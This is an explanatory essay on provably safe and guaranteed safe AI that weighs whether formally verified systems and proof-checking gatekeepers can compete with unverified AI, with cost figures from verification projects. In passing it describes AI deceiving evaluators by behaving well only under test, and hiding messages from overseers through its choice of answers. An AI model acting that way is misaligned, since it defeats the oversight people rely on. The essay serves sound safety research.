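# The competitiveness objection to provably safe AI: cost, timelines and the "only path" claim

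## What provably safe AI is and what the objection says

Provably safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems by mathematical proof. Its supporters want machines to act only when a proof shows that the action meets a requirement people have written down. The best-known version comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems* is subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that matches people at any intellectual task.

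Critics who raise the competitiveness objection often grant that such proofs would be worth having. A provable system is competitive if it can do the same work as an unverified one at similar cost, speed and quality. The critics doubt that provable systems can be competitive, that they can become so in time, or that anyone would choose them unprompted.

### A sorting routine and its proof

Programmers mostly check software by testing it. Testing can reveal bugs but can rarely show that none remain, because there are too many possible inputs to try, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) point out in *A benchmark for vericoding*. One of their examples is a security hole in Bash, a standard Unix program, that went unnoticed for 25 years. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement, called a specification, for every possible input.

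Sorting makes a good small case, and the online textbook *Software Foundations*, in its chapter *Sort*, works through one. The routine takes the first number off a list, sorts the rest in the same way, and then slots the number back in just before the first item that is at least as large. The specification for a sorting function $f$ fits on one line. For every list $al$,

$$\text{Permutation}(al,\ f(al)) \ \wedge\ \text{sorted}(f(al)).$$

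In words, the output contains the same items as the input, and they are in order. The first condition is needed because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the second.

The proof first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. It then uses induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already ordered. If the routine correctly orders every list of some length, it also orders every list one item longer, because it orders everything after the first item and then inserts that item. A similar argument shows that the routine never loses or duplicates an item. Together, these arguments cover lists of every length. A proof checker, a small program that tests whether each step of a proof is valid, then accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of who or what wrote it.

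The computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove the correctness of TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, which runs on billions of devices. They could not, because it contained a bug that crashes the program. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) describes the bug, a repaired version that is no slower, and a mechanical proof that the repaired version is free of the bug. Verification did not reduce performance in this case, though a sorting routine is much simpler than a chatbot.

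A proof covers only what the specification states. The textbook's proof of its sorting routine, for instance, does not cover running time or memory use. Nor can any proof show that the specification captures what its author had in mind. Princeton's copy of the chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis on this: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The gap between intention and specification is tiny for sorting, but it may be most of the problem for a requirement like "do not harm people". Equivalent specifications can also differ in how hard they make the proof. The textbook gives equivalent definitions of "sorted", one comparing neighbouring items and another comparing items at any two positions, and the proof is significantly harder with the second.

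### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the allowed length, so blind search is hopeless for anything interesting. Breaking the goal into parts helps. Tegmark and Omohundro compare one search through $2^{2n}$ candidates with two separate searches through $2^n$ each. For $n = 20$, that is about 1.1 trillion candidates against 2.1 million in total. Good human programmers already work this way, with an informal argument for each component and another for how the components fit together. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do it faster.

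Checking a proof is easier than finding one. The checker reads the proof once, in time proportional to its length. For Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker written in only 300 lines of Python. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise once found.

The proposal rests on this asymmetry. If an AI supplies a program together with a proof, people need a sound proof-checker and the right specification. They don't need to trust the AI or understand the program or the proof, which may run to millions of lines. A deceptive AI could still write a harmful program, but it could not produce a valid proof that the program meets a specification it violates. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They also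 want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to spot what it leaves out.

Vericoding is a recent term for having an AI write code together with a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. Bursuc and colleagues contrast it with "vibe coding", where the AI works from a description in ordinary language and nobody proves the code correct.

### The 2023 plan: replace the neural network

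Tegmark and Omohundro set out a path in three steps.

1. AI discovers algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI rewrites what it has discovered as proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification.
3. A global industry standard makes powerful hardware run only such code, with requirements that get stricter as the risk rises.

The first step, in which a neural network learns a task, is already routine. Neural networks translate, draw and converse better than any program people can write by hand, but what they learn is stored in a mass of numbers that nobody can read.

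The paper proposes two ways to do the rewriting. An AI might write the program itself, much as a physicist who can catch a ball can also write down the law of its fall. The paper concedes that putting all of its know-how into code may take an AI at the level of AGI, by which time some researchers think it would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the trained network from the inside and extract the algorithm, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark described an example in which he and the physicist Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers and used an automated tool to turn it into Python code. They then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark called this a toy example, which is fair because correct algorithms for addition were already known.

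The last step needs provably compliant hardware, meaning hardware proved to meet a specification. The central example is a chip that will not run code without a valid proof, but the authors also imagine drones that will not fly and DNA synthesisers that will not start without one. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories come first on their list, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They compare the regime to drug approval, except that the hardware itself would enforce the rules. Every maker of powerful chips would have to take part, so this step is as much a coordination problem as an engineering one.

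The authors expect, in a view they acknowledge is controversial, that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy" for easy verification. Neural networks would learn how to do a task, and ordinary verified software would then carry it out. Much of the argument about competitiveness is about whether such software can replace the networks without a loss of ability.

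### The 2024 proposal: keep the network and check what it does

A year later seventeen researchers, Tegmark and Omohundro among them, gathered this plan and several others under the name guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the family by three components:

- a world model, the formal description of the environment, which predicts what would follow from a given output of the AI;
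- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or failing that a bound on the probability that it does not.

In one example, an AI screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system has to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

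Sorting needed no world model because its specification mentions only inputs and outputs. Harm happens outside the computer, so a proof about harm is only as good as its model of the outside world. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent if the error rate is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if it is one in a million. The accuracy needed therefore depends heavily on how long the system must run between checks.

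Dalrymple and colleagues accept an AI built by any method, even one as hard to interpret as today's models, provided the verifier can establish that the AI or its output meets the specification. They give one short paragraph to replacing neural networks with verified software, which they call "a complementary approach".

The gatekeeper version takes this furthest. A gatekeeper is a component between an AI and the world that lets an action through only if the proof of its safety passes a check. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) made it the centre of a research programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. AI models help experts to write the world model and search for the proofs. The plan keeps the network that acts, but trains it further to make it easier to verify.

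Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one way to run such a system. Ammann, who co-authored the 2024 proposal and now directs the ARIA programme, borrows a design from control engineering in which a capable but unproven controller is in control, with a simple, conservative one as a backup. The system keeps checking, two steps ahead, that the backup could still return it to a safe state. If the backup could not, it takes over immediately. The proof then has to cover only the next couple of steps, whereas a proof about the capable controller's whole future might be infeasible.

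The literature does not clearly separate the two versions. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves remark in 2023 that even inscrutable AI systems could have to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend, which is the gatekeeper version. But the two versions have different drawbacks. Verified software that replaces the network has to reproduce everything useful the network could do. If a gatekeeper checks the network's actions instead, the network keeps its abilities, but someone has to model the domain, and the gatekeeper blocks even harmless actions when no proof of their safety is found. In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proving scales up, so human scrutiny has to shift there too.

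### Three claims inside one objection

Critics differ in which version of provably safe AI they address. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, takes the 2023 and 2024 papers together and argues, largely from engineering practice, that the physical world is too hard to model for either to deliver strong guarantees soon. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, treats the papers separately in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea of building verified software instead of generally capable AI "uncompetitive", but objects to world models because they only move the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality.

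On the other side, Tegmark and Omohundro defend replacing neural networks and also co-authored the broader 2024 proposal. Ammann defends only guaranteed safe AI, and expressly does not defend every use of formal methods. Ammann's reply could therefore succeed entirely without answering the objection to replacing neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds could also be right about explicit software without having shown that the gatekeeper approach fails.

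With that sorted out, the objection divides into three claims.

**Provable systems would lag in capability.** Hatfield-Dodds does not expect explicit software to beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, and so expects people to keep using unverified models for some tasks. If the proposal is a gatekeeper, the objection is instead that the gate works only in some domains. Ammann largely grants this, saying that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal safety specification.

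**The guarantees would come too late.** Dickson accepts that AI will help prove theorems, but sees the bottleneck in the earlier work of modelling and specification. On this view, major help with that work will come only from superintelligent AI, if it comes at all, and by then the guarantees will already have been needed. Ammann answers that AI assistants that aren't superintelligent can soon speed up the writing of models and specifications, with humans auditing the work.

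**Provably safe systems would not be adopted without coordination.** Dalrymple wrote down, as a sceptic's claim for the ARIA programme to test, that even if such systems existed, "no one would really use them" because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world of safe, limited tools would not stay that way, since anyone can ask a tool what action to take next, connect the answer to a robot and run the process in a loop.

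The third claim depends only partly on the first. Buyers would need little persuasion to adopt a provable system that did the same work at the same price. But the 2023 plan also requires that nobody run unproven code on powerful hardware, and good performance will not persuade people who want to do harm, so even a fully competitive version of the plan would still need its hardware standard.

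## The arguments: is proof the only path, and could provable systems keep up?

Provable systems might lag behind others, and whether that matters depends on the alternatives to proof. If proof is the only way to control powerful AI, everyone should agree to accept the lag. If other methods could also work, it makes sense to compare costs. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that proof is the only way. They think provable infrastructure is worth "possibly large amounts of expense". The world economy was about $105 trillion in 2023, and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

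### How strong is "only"?

Tegmark and Omohundro state the "only path" claim at three strengths. They call provable safety "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" in the abstract, and "likely the *only* way to avoid existential risk" in section 8, where they argue for the claim. In the title, they call it the only path to controllable AGI, without qualification.

The abstract's claim that only proof can guarantee safety is nearly true by definition if a guarantee means a mathematical proof. An AI without a guarantee might still behave well, and the paper itself distinguishes a world that "turns out to be safe" from one in which people can be highly confident of safety. The title rules out control by any other means, but nothing in the paper establishes this. The claim worth testing is in section 8, which forecasts that catastrophe is likely without proof. That forecast needs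 evidence about how other methods would fare.

### The argument from Gödel

Section 8 starts from the completeness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which is a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorems. A model of a set of axioms is any structure in which the axioms hold. The completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of the axioms has a proof from them. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

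1. If a safety property holds in every model of the axioms that describe a system, it has a proof.
2. So if it has no proof, it fails in some model.
3. Computers have only finitely many states, so there must be a real way to make the system violate the property.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will exploit it.
5. Humanity therefore needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

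Tegmark and Omohundro add that someone should write the proof down and check it, because otherwise people have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which an adversary can manipulate.

Step 3 is correct for a computer treated as an abstract machine because such a machine has finitely many states. In principle, one can check every state it can reach, and if none violates the property, the finished list is itself a proof, so the completeness theorem is hardly needed. With infinitely many states, the inference can fail. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some statements about whole numbers are true but have no proof from the chosen axioms. These statements are false only in exotic models containing extra "numbers" that nobody could ever count up to, so the missing proof doesn't indicate an exception among the ordinary whole numbers.

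"In principle" is doing a lot here. A machine with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

possible states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could write out a proof that goes through them one at a time. A far shorter proof may exist, as it does for sorting, where a short induction covers lists of every length. But the completeness theorem doesn't promise a short one, and complexity theorists have long conjectured that every proof system leaves some true properties of finite circuits without short proofs. Step 3 concerns properties that have no proof at all. In practice, people only ever know that they haven't found one.

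Step 4 has a different problem. A flaw can exist but take too long to find. SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some two files must share one. The claim "No two files have the same fingerprint" is therefore false and cannot be proved. Yet a generic search for such a pair takes about $2^{128}$ steps, which would take roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second.

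An attacker doesn't have to rely on brute-force search. Cryptographers found shortcuts that broke the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, and a powerful AI might find one for SHA-256. But that is a guess about how well AI will attack one particular function, and Gödel's theorem is irrelevant to it.

The 2023 plan itself relies on some flaws being too hard to find, so it would fail its own test if every flaw that exists counted as fatal. Its "provable contracts" are secure devices that check whether an action meets the rules before allowing it, partly by checking cryptographic signatures. A signing key is a finite string that an attacker could in principle guess, so it is strictly false that nobody can forge a signature without being given the key. Cryptographers typically prove only that forging a signature would be about as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and then assume that the problem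 is hard.

We can infer even less from a missing proof when the specification is stricter than safety requires. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could check that none of its proteins can pair with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. Ammann points out that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Such a therapy would have no proof of safety even if it were harmless.

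Conversely, a valid proof can leave out the route an attacker takes. Omohundro gives an example in the discussion below *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024). Most memory chips are vulnerable to an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software alone would not cover this attack. Omohundro proposes extending the formal model to the physics of the chip, but grants that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers.

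### The case without Gödel

Omohundro also makes the argument without relying on a theorem. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he writes that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe", and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability.

This is a better argument, because the history of computer security supports it. In the discussion of the 2024 post, Omohundro cites a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006, and voting machines in which hackers still find holes after decades of security work. The bugs in Bash and TimSort fit the same pattern. It is less clear how far the pattern extends, because an exploitable bug does not always lead to catastrophe, and people have mostly coped with insecure software by patching it and limiting the damage. Omohundro would reply that this worked against human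 attackers and that AI will be faster and more thorough, which is a prediction, though it may well be right.

Even if every unproved system is unsafe, proof is a *path* to safe AI only if people can produce the proofs. If they can't, it follows that no one should build such systems. One commenter on the 2024 post, drawing on experience in cryptography, doubted that the necessary definitions would be ready in time. Cryptographers had needed decades to formalise concepts that seemed much simpler than the AI-driven attacks Omohundro wants to guard against.

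Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proof is necessary because testing has limits. Test results carry over to real use only if the conditions are similar enough, and a deceptive AI might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. They note that OpenAI evaluated one of the models behind ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

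The bridge example supports using theory but gives little support to requiring formal proof, because engineers made bridges safer with approximate models, generous margins and inspections, without machine-checked proofs of whole bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves allow a quantitative safety case to rest on empirical arguments, theoretical arguments or both, though they expect a model-based approach to become necessary for more dangerous systems.

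They also concede that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route to achieving such guarantees", which one of them quoted to Hatfield-Dodds in the 2024 discussion. The concession is narrow, because they still ask for verifiable quantitative guarantees, and the other route they mention is close to the 2023 plan: using automated interpretability to extract a readable policy from a black-box system. Even so, Tegmark and Omohundro are both co-authors, and the concession is hard to reconcile with the words "only path" in the title of their own paper.

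Proof is therefore a strong candidate for the best kind of assurance where people can get it. But the arguments don't show that every other method fails, so it still matters what provable systems can do.

### Would verified software be any worse?

Tegmark and Omohundro expect no "performance hit" from replacing neural networks with verified software because, they argue, networks excel at learning but have no special advantage in execution. A network's parameters can vary smoothly, so a training algorithm can repeatedly work out which small change to each one would reduce the error. A search through possible Python programs can't be guided this way. Once trained, the network is just one parallel computation among many, and conventional software could be equally efficient. It might even be faster, they add, since networks do worse than older methods at some basic tasks, such as filling in values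 between data points when there are only a few variables.

The claim that nothing is lost depends on the verified software replicating what the network does, which critics doubt. A trivial replica, made of a short program for multiplying matrices and a file of several billion numbers, would be just as hard to prove anything about as the network. The plan needs a program whose structure supports a proof, and for many tasks nobody knows whether a manageable one exists. For example, nobody can write a precise specification of which grids of coloured pixels show a dog, and the best available description of that task may be the network itself.

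In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds uses "residual" to mean the tasks at which machine learning remains better. Someone still has to deal with the risks of using unverified models for these tasks, and using verified software for other tasks does not help.

Tegmark has since offered a reason to expect the residual to shrink. In the November 2025 talk, he conjectures that the extractable fraction of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence. Cats can't code, and people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. On this view, a system close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting what it knows as provably safe code. Tegmark says that if Yoshua Bengio devised a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio on board to steer.

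The conjecture could be true and still leave verified software further behind. Suppose a network has a total amount of knowledge $K$, of which a fraction $f$ is extractable. The software then lacks

$$(1-f)K.$$

If the network's total knowledge $K$ grows from 100 units to 300 while the extractable share $f$ rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the part that can't be extracted grows from 50 units to 90. Extraction has improved, but a rival who deploys the network itself has a bigger lead than before. To close the gap, the share that can't be extracted has to fall faster than total knowledge rises. Two species are weak evidence that it will, and the rocket is a favourable case because the physics is well understood and everyone agrees on what counts as arriving.

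### The gatekeeper reply

Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds, below Ammann's article, that "There is no need to eliminate machine learning!" The network can run any computation, as long as a gatekeeper stands between it and the world. Omohundro presents this as the focus of both the 2023 and the 2024 papers. That is a generous reading of the 2023 paper, which ends by envisioning a world where the only AGI anyone deploys consists of proof-carrying code. In late 2025, Tegmark was still urging people not to deploy their most powerful networks. He and Omohundro now emphasise different versions of the plan they originally wrote together.

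The gatekeeper does address one of Hatfield-Dodds's complaints, that model weights are far too complicated to reason about, because it checks only the proposed action. Omohundro and Ammann both largely agree with the complaint. One simple way to prove things about a network is to track the range within which each value must lie, but the ranges quickly become useless. Omohundro's example is $x - x$, which is always 0. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the method treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated and puts the answer between −1 and 1. Better methods keep track of such connections but need more computation. A commenter in the 2024 discussion objected that, for a large language model, the ranges would grow so wide that they ruled nothing out.

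Hatfield-Dodds also argues that tool AI is "unstable" because a simple loop lets a tool drive a robot. The loop does no harm if the robot's hardware refuses commands without a valid proof, but somebody can build a robot that doesn't refuse them. Omohundro worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be powerful enough to cause harm, so he wants the protection built into infrastructure. This reply to Hatfield-Dodds therefore works only if the hardware is in place wherever an AI could do serious damage.

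A gatekeeper for DNA synthesis might prevent useful research. Hatfield-Dodds took the 2023 proposal to mean that a synthesiser must prove each sequence safe for humans, and said that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that under the proposal a biosafety board would instead list permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would check that each order was on the list. That is easy to verify and answers the objection about microbiology, but it also blocks every new sequence until the board approves it, and much of what researchers want to make is new. Hatfield-Dodds had already set a related exercise in the 2024 discussion, which was to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on altering wild populations and on preventing pandemics.

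Software raises the same difficulty. Suppose the gatekeeper must stop an AI from exploiting a "zero-day", a security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In a forum discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic observed that a world model which can't distinguish such an exploit from safe code would have to block both, so nobody could run any code. Ammann's general answer to doubts about world models is that they need to be sound but not exact. For example, a model can guarantee that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. This is correct, and it works when the cautious bound still leaves room to do something useful. It often does for temperatures, but for arbitrary code someone first has to find a bound that separates the dangerous cases from the rest.

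### How much work could a gatekeeper let through?

In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro wrote that an AI which can't supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The commenter who had objected to the ranges replied that this would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification. A footnote limited this objection to a rule covering all potentially dangerous applications. The two may disagree less than it seems, depending on how many settings count as dangerous. A rule covering only nuclear weapons and DNA synthesisers would leave most of the economy unaffected, while one covering any agent with internet access would apply to a great deal of ordinary office work.

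Ammann argues that guaranteed safe AI suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Besides electrical grids and supply chains, Ammann includes research and development processes, water supplies, transport, and verified hardware and software. The approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless individual differences average out. Each application would be narrow, but Ammann thinks the same workflow could produce many of them, which together would cover a wide range of uses. Developers could also reuse a world model and specification with successive AI systems, spreading the cost.

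Ammann's answer to hidden messages adds a further restriction. An AI might get a message past its overseers through its choice among acceptable answers. With 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes proving that the answer is correct and that it is the only correct one, so the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This is elegant for a problem with one solution, but most work, such as writing a report or designing a kitchen, can be done acceptably in countless ways. Ammann allows a looser rule that caps the information in the choice, but then somebody has to decide how much is safe.

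A commenter below the article, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked what fraction of economically valuable work the proposal would cover if such AI were used only where people can formally verify that answers are sound and unique. One reply discussed how many bits an AI could safely send to a person, but nobody gave a fraction. The competitiveness objection depends largely on that number, and an advocate who could show that it was high would have answered much of the objection.

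The case for guaranteed safe AI can shift between two standards. In *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but insist on rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue for its importance. Hatfield-Dodds admits that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann is consistent, and claims only that the approach deserves serious investment as part of a wider portfolio. This more modest claim withstands most of the objections above. It also means that chatbots and much other general-purpose AI would have to be made safe by other means, which contradicts the "only path" claim.

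In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a fortune even without any worries about AI, so if such proofs were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind. The lack of such examples is reasonable evidence about what proofs cost when people had to do most of the work. It is weaker evidence about what they will cost now that AI can write them, and that cost has been falling.

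## What verification costs: finished projects and tests of AI provers

### The price when people wrote the proofs

The usual benchmark for the effort of writing a proof by hand is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that every other program on the machine relies on). Klein and colleagues (2009) proved its functional correctness, meaning that the code always does what its specification prescribes. This includes never crashing, but is a much stronger property. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) converts this to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

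Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. The proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of code, because the group left out the code that starts the machine, so the ratio was closer to 27 lines of proof for each verified line. Part of the work was also a one-off. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026), a summary of the 2009 paper, attributes about 11 person-years to the proof of seL4 itself, which leaves about nine of the 20. Trustworthy Systems mentions a lot of new research and new tools, some of which later projects could presumably reuse.

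The proof works by refinement. The team wrote an abstract description of what the kernel should do, then proved that the C code does only what the description allows. The proof relies on invariants, which are facts that must hold whenever an operation begins. One example is that every entry in the queue of waiting programs points to a program that still exists. People have to find these invariants and show that every operation preserves each one. If there were 50 invariants and 100 operations, that would take 5,000 small proofs, and a change to the code can invalidate many of them. Much of this work is laborious rather than deep, and a machine checks the result, so it is well suited to AI.

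seL4 was expensive to build, but Klein and colleagues report that it performs about as well as other fast kernels of the same family. The ratio of proof to code varies between projects. In CompCert, a verified compiler for C, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Kleppmann explains that such projects are rare because, for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs anyway. Verification is uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft, and Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. Kleppmann nevertheless predicted in December 2025 that verification would become mainstream, because AI was getting good at writing proofs and would probably need no expert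 guidance within a few years.

### Tests on small programs

The vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues is a large controlled test of this, with 12,504 specifications in three languages: 3,029 in Dafny; 2,334 in Verus, which adds proofs to the programming language Rust; and 7,141 in Lean, which mathematicians also use. The team took them from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and numerical library documentation. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines.

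One task represents binary numbers as lists of zeros and ones, and asks for a function that adds them. For all valid lists $a$ and $b$, the output must itself be a valid list, and

$$\text{value}(\text{add}(a,b)) = \text{value}(a) + \text{value}(b).$$

The model has to write the function and prove that it satisfies the specification. It passes if the language's checker accepts the file and a separate script finds no cheating, such as a command that makes the checker accept a step without proof. After a failure, the model gets the error messages and tries again. It has five attempts in total, or ten on a particularly hard set of problems about arithmetic with very large numbers.

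The team ran nine models from 2025, without any special training, on the tasks that survived its quality checks. These are the main results, which leave out a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications:

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,166 | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
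| Lean | 2,361 | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The paper's headline figures, in the last column, pool the results of nine models. Anyone willing to pay for all nine can get the pooled result, because the checker identifies the valid proof. On most other benchmarks, pooling would overstate how useful the models are, since a user wouldn't know which answer to trust.

Dafny passes many routine steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model must guide the proof more explicitly. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models were trained on much more Lean mathematics than Lean program verification. Verus requires proofs about machine-level details, such as numbers too big for their allotted memory. On the large-number tasks, the nine models together solved 48 per cent in Dafny and 5 per cent in Verus. Across the benchmark, the programs were easy for models to write but the proofs were hard, and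 models failed more often as solutions got longer.

Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older Dafny test rose from 68 to 96 per cent in just over a year. The test consists of 782 existing programs, to which the model only adds the hints that the verifier needs. These figures overstate the gain a little, because 68 per cent is the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, and 96 per cent is the combined score of a pool of models. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent, so the best model's failure rate still fell from 32 per cent to 11.

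These scores are more than a year old, and some newer work tests models inside existing projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, pairs the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs within a code repository. But the most striking results of 2026 are proofs about software already in use.

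### Proofs about real software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether any crash it.

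EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems, each stating that the test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on *every* input under 64 MB. An input near that limit has about 500 million bits, so each theorem covers more than $2^{500,000,000}$ possible inputs.

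The guarantee holds only within a model of the computer, in which the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor (an open chip design) with a fixed memory budget and a simulated version of Linux. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the model excludes multithreading, code that a program loads while running, and faulty hardware. The property is also much weaker than seL4's. A library that unpacked a file incorrectly but didn't crash would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the result.

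In at least one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for its format. It also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. But the 123 libraries are not a random sample, because they include only successes. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not verify, and some of the proofs are about code that Claude had first repaired.

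The proofs are about 180 million lines long, 900 times the length of seL4's. According to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions typically has 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. AI has therefore not made proofs shorter, but their length matters much less because nobody has to write or read them.

EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's post, and if all of them had worked full time for four weeks, the total would be 60 person-weeks, or a little over one person-year. This is a rough guess, and it excludes earlier work on the tools and the model of the processor. But a single kernel took 20 person-years, so a gap would remain even if the guess were well off, and even allowing for the weaker property.

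Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET gives a price, but AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so a rough estimate is possible. If a line of proof takes 10 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, the finished text would cost $45,000, or less than $400 per library. Failed attempts and rereading might multiply that by 100, to $4.5 million, or about $37,000 per library. Scripts may have produced some of the lines, which would lower the cost. All these inputs are assumptions, but even $37,000 per library is less than a year's salary for a software engineer in many countries.

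Other practitioners have had similar success, generally with experts still involved. The security firm Zellic works on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers the whole run of an x86 Linux program, including the program's built-in standard C library. Leip credits frontier models and expert human guidance. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when the coding agent Claude Code was new, describes it as surprisingly good at complex proof steps but in need of a human "project manager".

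*who watches the watchers* describes a small-scale project in which ten AI agents built a version of zlib in Lean and proved it correct on their own. Someone then used Claude to attack the result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that there were no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs. The attack did uncover two bugs, both in places that the proofs did not cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

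### Does cheap proof make safety cheap?

AI has made software proofs much cheaper. Whether it makes safety cheaper depends on how much of the total cost came from proofs. Dickson thinks the bottleneck is modelling and specification, but Ammann expects AI to speed those up too.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the cost goes on specification and modelling, and that everything else becomes $k$ times cheaper. The whole project then becomes cheaper by a factor of

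$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}.$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The illustrative figures below show how an initial total cost of 100 units changes when everything except specification and modelling becomes 100 times cheaper.

| Specification and modelling | Everything else, before | New total | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10.9 | about 9 times |
| 40 | 60 | 40.6 | about 2.5 times |
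| 80 | 20 | 80.2 | about 1.25 times |

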